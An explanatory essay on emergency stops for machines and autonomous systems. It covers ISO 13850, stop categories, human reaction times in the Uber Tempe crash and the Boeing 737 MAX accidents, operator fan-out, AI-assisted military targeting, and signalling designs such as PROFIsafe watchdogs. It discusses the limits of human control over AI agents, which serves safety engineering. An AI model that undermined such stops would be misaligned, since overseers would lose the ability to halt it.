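# Emergency Stops for Autonomous Systems: What Makes a Stop Reliable and What Human Oversight Alone Does Not Provide

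## What an emergency stop is and what it must do

An emergency stop is a function that lets a person bring a machine or an automated process to a safe condition with one deliberate action, whatever its ordinary controls are doing. Most people know it as the red mushroom-shaped button on a yellow plate. Factories have used such buttons for decades, and the rules for them are detailed and mostly settled. Designers and lawmakers now want the same function for mobile robots, driverless cars, drones and AI agents (systems in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, software or machines). This function is easiest to understand on a machine without AI.

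On a lathe, for example, a motor might turn a steel workpiece at 600 revolutions a minute while a powered magnetic clamp, called a chuck, holds it in place. The operator sees the workpiece start to wobble and hits the red button, which forces apart two electrical contacts that must be closed for the lathe to run. A safety relay monitoring this circuit detects the loss of current and sends a stop command to the motor drive. The drive brakes the spindle over, say, two seconds and then blocks power to the motor so that the motor can't produce any turning force. The spindle makes about ten more turns before it stops. The chuck stays powered throughout, because the workpiece would fly across the workshop if the chuck let go. The button stays in until the operator has found the fault and twists the button to release it. The lathe still won't run until someone presses the separate start button.

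### The rules in ISO 13850

Nearly every step in that sequence follows from ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that runs to eleven pages in English. The first edition (1996) grew out of a 1992 European standard, and the second (2006) tightened the rules on latching and reset. The 2015 text is the third edition, and it entered a periodic review in October 2025.

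Under ISO's definition, an emergency stop must avert an arising hazard or reduce an existing one, whether to people, the machine or the work in progress, and a single human action must start it. The definition has barely changed since 1996. The single-action requirement rules out, for example, a control that requires a password or a second click to confirm.

Once triggered, the emergency stop function overrides every other function in every operating mode, but it must not disable other protections, such as fire suppression or the means of freeing a trapped person. It must also be available at all times, a requirement that was missing from the general clauses of the 1996 edition but had been added by 2006. This is hard to guarantee when the button is on a portable control box, because someone can unplug the box and the red button will look the same as a working one. Under the 2006 edition,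 designers must take care that nobody confuses the two. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the button itself, *Low-voltage switchgear and controlgear* (2026), now has an annex on illuminated buttons whose colour shows whether they are active.

The stop must also remain in effect after the button is released. Under the 1996 rules, the button must latch when pressed, and it must be impossible for it to latch without generating the stop command. If the device breaks, generating the command takes priority over latching. These clauses rule out a button that stays down and looks pressed but has not stopped anything. The button standard also requires what IEC calls direct opening action, in which the movement of the button separates the contacts through rigid parts, so a weak spring cannot leave the circuit closed.

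Someone must reset an emergency stop by hand, and the reset may permit a restart but must not cause one. If people have pressed several buttons, the 1996 edition requires the machine to stay stopped until someone has reset them all. *Safety of machinery* (2025), ISO's draft revision of its basic machine-safety standard ISO 12100, allows the reset only at the place where the stop began, so the person resetting it can see whether somebody's arm is still in the machine. Under the 1996 edition, whoever resets a rope-operated stop along a conveyor should be able to see the whole rope or else inspect its full length first.

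The 2015 edition of the ISO standard requires that the machine come to rest without creating new hazards and "without any further intervention". The design must also ensure that the decision to press the button "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects". An operator who has to wonder whether stopping will make things worse will hesitate, so the standard makes the designer responsible for working out the effects in advance. This is achievable for a lathe, but it is much less clear that any design could achieve it for a car in the fast lane or a drone above a crowd.

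Each button normally covers the whole machine. ISO allows a smaller span of control where stopping all the linked machinery would create hazards or needlessly disrupt production, but people at the button must then be able to tell what it stops. The general requirements don't set a stopping time in seconds, so the designer of each machine has to determine how quickly it should stop. The EU's Machinery Directive, the law that ISO 13850 supports in Europe, requires only that the device stop the hazardous process "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks".

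### Other stops that look similar

A machine usually has several kinds of stop. Operators use the normal stop at the end of a job, but the European Commission's guide to the Machinery Directive (2024) also treats it as a safety feature. It must take priority over the start controls, so that one worker's start command cannot cancel another's stop, and the power to the moving parts must go off once the machine is still. Where an operator wants a quick restart, the directive also allows an "operational stop" that leaves the power on, provided that the control system monitors and maintains the standstill.

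A protective stop works without an operator, even if nobody has noticed the danger. Opening an interlocked guard triggers one, as does breaking the beams of a light curtain with an arm. In narrow cases, the machine may restart by itself when the worker closes the guard or withdraws the arm, which saves effort on machines with a short work cycle. The European Commission accepts this only with extra protection against unexpected starts. After an emergency stop, the machine may never restart by itself. The most important difference, however, is that an emergency stop requires someone to notice the danger and press the button.

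Emergency switching-off cuts the electrical supply when the danger is electrical, as when someone is touching a live conductor. It is easy to confuse with an emergency stop, partly because the same model of button can serve for both. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2016), the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, known as IEC 60204-1, covers the devices for each in separate clauses. The distinction matters because an emergency stop can leave electrical dangers in place. The lathe's emergency stop protects a worker from the spindle by stopping it, but the chuck and the terminals in the electrical cabinet still have power, so a worker in danger from the wiring is not safe.

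### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

IEC 60204-1 classifies stops by what happens to the power supplied to a machine's actuators (the motors, cylinders and other parts that produce motion). In a category 0 stop, the actuators lose power immediately. The standard's term for this, as reproduced by the control equipment maker Schneider Electric, is an "uncontrolled stop", because nothing controls how the machine slows down. Switching off a machine's mains isolator has this effect, according to the manual for JVL's *Integrated Servo Motors MAC050*. In a category 1 stop, the actuators keep their power until they have brought the machine to rest, and then lose it. In a category 2 stop, the actuators bring the machine to rest and keep their power afterwards.

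The category numbers do not rank the stops by safety. Cutting the power is often the fastest and safest choice for a small motor working against friction. But a heavy spindle without power coasts unless a mechanical brake catches it, and a drive that brakes it actively can stop it much sooner. The material being worked can also make a sudden loss of power risky. Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations* gives the example of a cold rolling mill, which holds metal sheet under high tension. A category 1 stop lowers the tension on a set ramp, while a sudden loss of power would leave the sheet under tension, and it might then break. Modern motor drives have both kinds of stop built in. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* matches the drive function "safe torque off" to category 0 and "safe stop 1", the function in the lathe, to category 1.

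An emergency stop may be category 0 or category 1, depending on the machine's risk assessment. Category 2, which leaves the power on, is not allowed. The 1996 edition of the ISO standard ties this rule to the removal of power, and gives as examples switching off a motor, declutching the moving parts from their source of energy, and blocking the fluid supply to a hydraulic ram. The European Commission gives the reason for removing power in its comments on ordinary stops. While the power is on, only the control system keeps a stopped machine still, and a fault in that system can start it moving. A motor without power stays still whatever commands the software sends. The fault behind an emergency may well be in the control system, and an emergency stop that relied on that system to hold the machine still would then fail.

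The rule allows some exceptions. ISO lets auxiliary equipment such as magnetic chucks and brakes keep working, so the chuck on the lathe keeps its power, and the European Commission accepts continued power where a part would otherwise fall. The rule is much harder to apply to a machine that cannot stand without power, such as a two-legged robot.

### A back-up to guards and safe design

ISO sets a fixed order for making a machine safe. The designer first removes hazards through the design, then fits guards and protective devices against those that remain, and finally warns the user about any that are left. The draft of ISO 12100 lists the emergency stop separately from these steps, among the "complementary" measures, which also include arrangements for rescuing trapped people. Under ISO 13850, designers must not use an emergency stop as a substitute for safeguarding.

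According to the European Commission, an emergency stop "does not itself provide protection". It helps only if somebody notices the danger, understands it and presses the button before the harm is done, whereas a guard protects even a worker who is looking the other way. If a workpiece comes loose from a lathe and flies off within half a second, a steel enclosure will catch it, but the button will make no difference. For the same reason, the directive does not require an emergency stop on machines where it would not reduce the risk, for instance because it could not stop them appreciably faster than the normal stop without creating new dangers. The draft of ISO 12100 goes a little further. If a designer cannot stop the process quickly without adding hazards, "it should be questioned" whether an emergency stop is the best solution.

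Guards deal with the hazards that the designer thought of, but a stop button also works against those that nobody thought of. This is also the reasoning in the standards, and it is why most machines must have one. This advantage is greater for AI agents, whose failures are harder to list in advance. The draft of ISO 12100 has added the "self-evolving behaviour" of AI to what designers must consider when they identify hazards. But operators don't react any faster when failures are hard to predict, so the stop is no more dependable even though it is needed more. This limit matters when a law makes a person's power to intervene one of its main safeguards, as some human oversight duties do.

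### From the hazard to standstill

ISO 13850 divides emergency stop equipment into input, processing and output. On the lathe, these are the button, the safety relay, and the drive and any brakes. A diagram in the 1996 edition includes contactors (heavy-duty power switches), valves, clutches and brakes in the emergency stop even when the machine also uses them in normal operation. The stop is therefore seldom completely separate from the ordinary controls, and a shared part that fails can disable both.

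Another diagram in the 1996 ISO text shows the emergency stop as a timeline that begins before anyone touches the button, when "a person becomes aware" that a stop is necessary. The stop chain covers everything between the hazard and standstill, and consists of noticing, deciding, signalling, the safety logic, the actuator and the braking. The chain fails if any link fails, and its total time is the sum of the times its links take.

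The response time is the time from the start of a stop demand to the end of the hazardous motion or action. For the lathe, it is a little over two seconds from the push of the button. If the operator took one second to see the wobble and reach the button, the spindle made ten turns at full speed in that second, as many as during all of the braking.

A latency bound is the maximum delay that the design guarantees, not the typical delay. Suppose a radio link almost always delivers a stop signal in 20 milliseconds but takes three seconds when the channel is busy. Its average delay is short, but anyone calculating how far to keep people from the machine has to use the three seconds. If they don't know the maximum delay, they can't calculate a safe distance.

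The safe state is the condition in which the stopped system no longer causes harm. For the lathe, this means that the spindle has stopped, the motor has no power and the chuck still holds the workpiece. Standing still is often part of a safe state but is not always enough, because two stopped rollers can still trap a person's hand. The Machinery Directive therefore requires the emergency stop to trigger or permit further movements where people need them, such as opening a gap to free someone who is trapped.

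### Five questions for any stop

ISO's draft defines machinery as an assembly with at least one moving part. An AI agent that transfers money or deletes files has no moving parts, so none of these rules binds its developer. The reasoning behind the rules still carries over well enough, and it yields five questions for assessing an emergency stop on a lathe, a car or a software agent. The questions are drawn from the engineering standards, but no standards body has issued them as a list, and nobody can certify a product against them.

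1. Does the stop act within a known maximum time? ISO 13850 sets no figure, but the rules for guards presuppose one. Under the Machinery Directive a guard must stay locked if a person could open it and reach the danger before the motion has ended, and no designer can decide that without knowing how long the machine takes to stop.

2. Does it work when the agent's software fails? ISO counts a malfunction of any part of the machine among the possible causes of an emergency. A stop that needs the cooperation of the faulty part offers nothing in that case. The directive applies the same logic to the power supply: a stop command, once given, must hold even if the supply then fails.

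3. Does it end in a safe state? This is the requirement that stopping create no additional hazards and need no further intervention.

4. Has anyone shown that it is reliable? ISO 13850 refers designers to separate standards that grade safety functions by how rarely they fail dangerously, on scales such as performance levels. The IEC standard for the button prescribes durability tests, along with shock, vibration and hammer tests, and a method for deriving failure data from the results. A manufacturer's assurance that the stop works is not evidence of this kind.

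5. Can someone with authority reach it? The 1996 edition asks for buttons within easy reach of the operator "and others who may need to operate them". The word "authority" is an addition to the standards, which hardly need it, because on a factory floor anyone who can reach the button can use it. With a driverless car or an AI agent the stop may sit behind a login, in another company's control room or with a manager who is asleep, and the person who sees the harm may have no means of ending it.

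## The person who must notice the danger and press the button

The stop chain starts with a person, who is usually its slowest and least predictable part. The lathe operator had an easier job, standing at the machine, knowing what a wobbling workpiece meant, and having only one button to press. The supervisor of an automated car or a pilot dealing with a software fault may be looking elsewhere when the danger arises, may misread what they see, or may have to choose between responses that carry their own risks.

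A person has to notice that something has changed, understand that it is dangerous, decide what to do and then act. Researchers seldom time these steps separately, because understanding and deciding have no outward signs. The best measurements come from automated driving and cover the whole sequence.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies in which a driver had to take control back from an automated car. Take-over time ran from the car's request to take over, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies gave 520 average times from 4,556 participants, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds.

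Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds to takeover time on average. Drivers took a second longer on their first takeover than on their second. They took about 1.4 seconds longer to respond to a purely visual request than to a sound or a vibration, and having their eyes closed added about 1.2 seconds, although few studies tested either. Age had no consistent effect. Drivers also took 1.35 seconds longer when the experiment gave them more time, and the slowest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. Some of the long times therefore reflect drivers who saw no need to hurry. The average in urgent situations was 2.25 seconds.

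A designer can't use these averages to set a latency bound. The standard deviation measures how much the group averages differ, so it doesn't show how slow the slowest driver was. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individuals could have taken much longer, and that collisions are the outliers. Conditions that slowed drivers on average also made their times more variable, with a correlation of 0.82. Earlier reviews summarised by Zhang and colleagues judged anything under seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver and about ten seconds adequate, which is several times the average response.

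People would probably take longer to press an emergency stop than these figures suggest. In 486 of the 520 conditions, the car asked the driver to take over, whereas the operator of an emergency stop must notice the danger unprompted. Nearly all the experiments also took place in simulators, and only five of the 129 studies used a real car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, warns that times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. The review reports the same mean and range as Zhang and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm the 2.72-second figure.

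Newer research has moved to ordinary driving. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) covers cars with Level 2 automation, which can steer and keep their distance but need a driver who watches constantly. These drivers often step in without any request from the car, which makes it hard to decide when to start timing their response. The study therefore counts backwards from the moment the automation switched off to the driver's first action. This is sensible, but it does not show how long the danger had been visible before the driver acted.

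### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental software was driving the car, a modified Volvo XC90, while one employee supervised from the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and a camera that faced the employee, and published the result as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

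| Seconds before impact | Uber's driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has detected nobody | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian about 107 metres ahead and labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second, without an alert | Looking down |
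| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown, at 40.5 mph (65 km/h) | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off as the operator takes over | Starts to steer left, at 39 mph (63 km/h) |
| 0.7 after impact | Off | Brakes |

The software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was walking into the car's path. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. If braking within the software's limit could no longer prevent a collision, the car would only sound an alert and slow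 gradually, rather than brake as hard as it could to reduce the impact.

Uber was therefore relying on the operator to handle emergencies. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to spot the pedestrian and start to respond. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and full braking within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped it in time. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues collected, drivers who were supposed to be watching the road took 2.14 seconds on average, slightly too long. The comparison is rough because Uber told its operators to keep their hands and feet hovering over the controls, which should have made them faster. Even late braking would have reduced the speed of the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, but even an operator who did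 the job properly had little time to spare.

This operator was streaming a video on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds straight. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert because it was switching itself off, and she took control three seconds later. That was roughly as fast as the average driver in the experiments, but in the fatal emergency the alarm came only 0.2 seconds before impact.

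The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, a protective stop, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking switched on, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's braking on.

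According to the NTSB, the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. The agency also blamed Uber's weak supervision of its operators. Five months before the crash, the company had begun sending out one operator per car instead of two, and supervisors rarely reviewed the camera recordings. After the crash, Uber went back to two operators and limited each operator's time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. It also installed a camera system that alerts operators when they look away for several seconds.

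### Why it is hard to watch a machine that works

Uber's new cameras address a problem common among people who supervise automated systems. The NTSB concluded that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. It called the operator's distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", which means monitoring a system poorly because it rarely fails. She had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. In the research the NTSB reviewed, which ranged from air traffic control to simulated industrial plants, people were worse at detecting failures when failures were rare. Making a machine more reliable therefore tends to make its supervisor less likely to notice when it fails.

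Attention also fades when there is no automation to trust. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this after wartime radar operators had missed signals during long watches. In his 1948 paper, *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, participants spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in small, regular steps. They had to press a key when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They missed roughly one in six of these jumps in the first half-hour and more than one in four after that, although the signal had not changed. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. Telling people to concentrate does little to prevent it, since Mackworth's participants had no other task.

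Automation bias is a separate problem, in which people let a machine's output replace their own checking. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, published in 1999. Students did a simulated flying task that included watching gauges, and some had an automated aid that pointed out important events. When the aid missed an event, students who had it caught the event 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had only the gauges. Some also followed the aid's advice when the gauges plainly contradicted it. An operator whose screen shows "all normal" can therefore be slower to press an emergency stop button than one with no screen.

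The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in 1983 why engineers keep putting people in this position. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* describes designers who regard the human operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can. They leave the operator to do whatever they could not automate and to monitor the rest, although people are bad at monitoring. The operator's skills then fade for lack of practice, yet the operator has to take over when something goes wrong, which may require more skill than normal running. Bainbridge also pointed out that if a computer decides faster than a person can, or uses more information, the person can't check each decision in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

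Her argument applies most strongly to systems that fail suddenly and rarely. It is weaker where operators practise regularly or the process is slow enough for them to diagnose the fault properly. Airline pilots practise for emergencies and work in pairs. The pilots in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents were trained and paying attention, but they struggled to understand the fault.

### The Boeing 737 MAX: quick reactions, slow understanding

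Boeing had added software to the 737 MAX, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that pushed the nose down when the aircraft met the air at too steep an angle. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure that angle, and it lowered the nose by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. When the sensor gave false readings, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

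Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond to such a fault within four seconds, according to the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020). In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to it, and called the condition "catastrophic". CBS News reported that this 2012 result appeared in six internal Boeing reports, but that neither the regulator nor the airlines heard of it. Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response time were wrong.

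The test conditions were also too easy. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, Boeing moved the stabiliser in the simulator without reproducing the false sensor reading that would move it in flight. In the real flights, that reading also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall, and triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. The crews had to identify one fault from several symptoms while holding the nose up by force. Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, said the crews had not reacted as Boeing and the regulator had assumed.

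The pilots reacted quickly. On the accident flight, the Lion Air captain pulled back on the column less than two seconds after MCAS first activated. A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. They pulled back within two to three seconds, but needed three minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, they survived partly because a third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, recognised what was happening. On his instructions, they disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor with two cut-out switches and flew on to Jakarta.

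Those switches were the nearest thing the aircraft had to an emergency stop for MCAS. The captain left their use out of the maintenance log, so the next crew lacked the most useful clue. That crew countered more than 20 nose-down movements but never identified the fault as a runaway stabiliser, and so did not carry out the procedure for one.

The Ethiopian crew did find the switches, and the data indicate that they used them after the second nose-down movement. This cut off both MCAS and the electric trim, which pilots normally use to move the stabiliser back. The stabiliser stayed tilted too far nose-down, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The remaining way to move it was to turn a wheel by hand. Ethiopia's preliminary accident report records that the first officer tried this and said it was not working. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered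 two short electric trim movements, which suggests that the switches were on again. Five seconds later MCAS moved the stabiliser once more and the nose dropped. The switches had stopped MCAS as designed, but they left the aircraft in an unsafe state and removed the easiest way to correct it.

### How many systems one person can supervise

The crews of those aircraft each supervised one machine, but companies that run robots, vehicles or AI agents would like one person to supervise many. Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one operator can handle the fan-out, and estimate it by dividing the length of a robot's full working cycle by the time it needs the operator during that cycle. If a robot works alone for nine and a half minutes and then needs help for 30 seconds, the fan-out is 10 minutes divided by 0.5 minutes, or 20.

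An operator with 20 such robots has no spare time to deal with an emergency. With ten, the operator is busy half the time, so a sudden danger has about an even chance of arising while they are helping another robot. If they finish that task first, they may turn to the danger up to 30 seconds late, and only then begin to understand it. Fan-out is therefore useful for planning routine work but overstates how many machines a person can stop in time. The safe number depends on how fast each machine can do harm and whether several might fail together. A bad software update could cause trouble in all ten robots at once, and an operator who has to stop them one by one will reach the last too late.

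Military targeting is an extreme case of people overseeing a large volume of decisions. The US military's Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence, and suggests targets for people to approve. In the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the US military struck roughly 1,000 targets, according to The Decoder, or an average of one every 86 seconds. OODA Loop relays a similar account from three people familiar with the system, and other press reports put the number above 1,000. The pace was exceptional that day. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about one every four minutes.

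The time available to review each target depended on how many teams worked in parallel. At an average of one target every 86 seconds, ten teams working around the clock would each have had more than 14 minutes per target, and a hundred teams would have had almost two and a half hours. Staff may also have examined many of the targets before the war began. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 personnel use Maven, but that number includes every kind of user and does not show how many approve strikes. No single person could have given every target serious thought at the average rate. Judging the quality of the review would require knowing how many people approved targets, how long each of them took, what evidence they saw and how often they refused.

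The Decoder describes what academics call "decision compression", in which AI cuts the planning of complex strikes from days or weeks to minutes or seconds. According to the Arms Control Association, a US strike on the first day of the Iran war hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly students. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November.

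Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's AI model, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*. He may well be right that a human makes the final decision, but that does not establish how much time and information the human had.

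An emergency stop prevents harm only if someone presses it, whereas a strike that needs approval does not happen if the person responsible does nothing. Being slow is therefore safer when approving a strike, as long as commanders accept the delay. If they expect a certain pace, the easiest way to keep up is to agree with the machine, which automation bias also encourages. An expert interviewed by Fortune (2026) argued that a person must remain accountable whatever the level of automation. That may be legally right, but accountability does not give anyone more time to check a target.

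### When a human stop works

People are still useful in the stop chain because they can recognise dangers that no sensor or program was designed for. Uber's software never identified the woman in Tempe as a pedestrian, although any driver looking at the road would have recognised a person pushing a bicycle. The pilot in the spare seat worked out the fault from the aircraft's behaviour, although none of the alerts identified it. Another Uber operator had taken control when an oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane, and steered away from it but hit a parked car.

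Volvo's automatic braking could probably have prevented the death in Tempe without a person having to notice the danger, and unlike a human operator, it doesn't need rest breaks. A human-operated stop is more useful against unfamiliar dangers that develop slowly, but only under certain conditions.

First, the operator of a stop needs enough time for the slowest credible response, including the time to understand an unfamiliar fault. The Lion Air crew that survived had almost four minutes to find the answer because they could hold the aircraft steady while they looked. Their helper also had no flying to do, which is a good argument for having a second person whose only job is to watch.

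Operators also need the right information. Most 737 MAX pilots did not know that MCAS existed, and the crew of Lion Air flight 610 did not know how their colleagues had dealt with its malfunction the day before. The crews already had several warnings that pointed away from the cause, so more would not necessarily have helped. An alert that identified the faulty sensor would have been more useful.

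Training makes a measurable difference. In the take-over experiments, one previous attempt made drivers a second faster. For pilots, recognising a runaway stabiliser rather than missing it made a far larger difference. Boeing had assumed that crews would remember the procedure, but the training for pilots moving to the MAX did not review it. Practice has to include the confusing version of the fault, with all its alarms, because simpler exercises teach people to expect an emergency that is easy to recognise.

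Finally, nobody should be punished for stopping the system. An operator who expects a reprimand for a false alarm will wait for more certainty, which lengthens the response time. Neither the Tempe crash nor the 737 MAX accidents tested this condition directly. On Toyota's assembly lines, workers pull a cord when they see a problem. A team leader comes to help, and the line stops if they can't fix the problem in time. Toyota treats pulling the cord as part of the job, so an unsure worker has no reason to hold back.

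## How the stop command reaches the machine

Once someone presses the button, the command has to reach whatever cuts the power or applies the brakes. A wire can break, a battery can run down or a radio signal can fade. Engineers can't prevent all of these faults, so they have to decide in advance what the machine will do when the signal disappears, and in most cases it should stop.

### The hardwired loop

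A lathe's motor can run only while current flows through the contacts of its emergency stop button. Engineers call these contacts "normally closed" because they stay closed until someone presses the button. Pressing it interrupts the current, and so does a cut cable, a loose terminal or a failed power supply. Any of these faults will halt production, but it can't leave the lathe running with a stop button that doesn't work.

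A short circuit is more dangerous than a break. If a forklift crushes the cable and two conductors touch, the current can bypass the button, and pressing it will have no effect. Designers therefore often run two circuits, called channels, through two sets of contacts in the same button, and either channel can stop the machine. The relay also compares the channels. If only one opens when someone presses the button, the relay blocks a restart until the fault is gone.

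The same doubling is useful at the other end of the circuit. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a Siemens reference design in which two contactors cut the power. If the contacts of one weld shut, the other can still cut the power. The controller monitors both because otherwise the first failure would go unnoticed until the second contactor also failed.

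According to the sensor manufacturer Leuze, a single channel may meet the minimum performance level for an emergency stop, and several buttons can share a circuit so that pressing any of them breaks it. A touchscreen is not acceptable as an emergency stop. Control Design's *What are the different acceptable types of e-stop devices?* explains that a touchscreen has no contacts to force apart and can lose power or be reprogrammed.

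### A kill switch that needed a signal

A stop can also work the other way round, so that the machine keeps running unless a command arrives. The Australian company Alauda built a 95-kilogram racing drone with this kind of stop. *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), a report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), describes what happened when the company flew the drone before about 200 guests at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England in July 2019.

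Just over a minute after take-off, the pilot lost control of the drone. A colleague tried to use the kill switch, which meant typing a command into a laptop with a radio transmitter hanging from its USB cable. The command had no effect. The drone climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick, and stayed up until its battery ran down. It fell into a field 40 metres from occupied houses, but nobody was hurt.

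The kill switch controlled a relay that supplied power to the flight controller. When the switch had no power, the relay stayed closed and the drone kept flying. Alauda chose this design so that a faulty kill switch would not bring down a working drone. The relay was "normally closed", like the contacts in the lathe's button, but losing the signal left the drone in the air, whereas it stops the lathe.

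The radio link to the aircraft's kill switch worked in only one direction, so nobody on the ground could tell whether it was still connected. The crew had used the switch successfully before take-off, but their check of radio reception across the flying area covered only the ordinary flight controls. After the crash, investigators found that a relay and a battery lead had come off the switch's circuit board. Once these were reattached, the switch worked every time, so it isn't clear why it failed in flight.

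The AAIB concluded that with the relay wired the other way, a failed kill switch would have cut the power. It would also have been safer to trigger the switch automatically as soon as the drone lost its control link. The drone would still have crashed, but on ground kept clear of people if it was inside the display area.

### Replacing the current with messages

A wireless stop can imitate the hardwired loop by replacing the current with a stream of messages. The transmitter sends "safe to run" many times a second, and the receiver keeps the motors enabled only while these messages arrive. Pressing the button changes the message to "stop". If no messages arrive, a timer called a watchdog runs out and triggers the stop.

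Besides losing messages, a network can corrupt them, repeat them, deliver them late or in the wrong order, or send them to the wrong machine. An old "safe to run" message that arrives after someone has pressed the button could keep the machine moving. IEC 61784-3, the international standard for safety messages on industrial networks, covers the main remedies. According to iTeh Standards, these include sequence numbers, timestamps, time limits, authentication of the connection and checks for corrupted data.

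PROFIsafe, a widely used protocol in the same family of standards, combines several of these. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *PROFIsafe System Description* (2016) explains how it works:

1. The safety controller and the device each keep a counter, and the two counters advance together. The sender uses its counter and the contents of the message to calculate a 32-bit checksum, a number that should change if anything in the message changes.
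2. The ordinary network carries the message and checksum along with its other traffic.
3. The receiver repeats the calculation with its own counter. The result won't match if the message is corrupted, out of date or out of order. Each connection also has its own code, which exposes messages meant for another machine.
4. If everything matches, the receiver restarts its watchdog and sends a reply.
5. If no valid message arrives in time, the device goes to its safe state, which usually means switching its outputs off. Normally, it can't resume until a person has acknowledged the fault.

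Messages can queue inside network equipment, so a stream of them could arrive at a steady pace and in the right order, yet be two seconds old. Requiring a reply to each message reveals this delay, but the extra trip takes time. *Converging Safety and Security* (Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl, 2026) found that adding a safety protocol of this type on a private 5G network raised the average delay from 15 to 27 milliseconds.

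Because all the checks happen at the two ends, nobody has to certify the cables, switches and radios in between. Engineers call this the "black channel" principle. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International puts the rate of dangerous failures below one per billion hours, whatever network carries the messages. That figure covers only transmission errors, so a faulty device at either end can still prevent the stop.

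The checksum doesn't protect against deliberate forgery either, since anyone who knows the rules and the codes can calculate a valid one. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International therefore wants these networks kept behind security gateways. A draft European standard, prEN 50742, calls for cryptographic protection of the safety messages themselves. Beuster and colleagues found that cryptography added almost no computing time but made the messages longer. On one short-range radio system, eight devices could share a track without a safety protocol, four with one, and two with cryptography added, partly because of the longer messages.

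### How long to wait before stopping

The black channel can make a poor network safe but not reliable. If too many messages go missing, the machine will keep stopping when there is no danger. These false stops can also become a safety problem. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International warns that frequent false stops may tempt staff to tamper with the safety function or remove it. The designer has to choose a watchdog time short enough to protect people and long enough to tolerate ordinary message losses.

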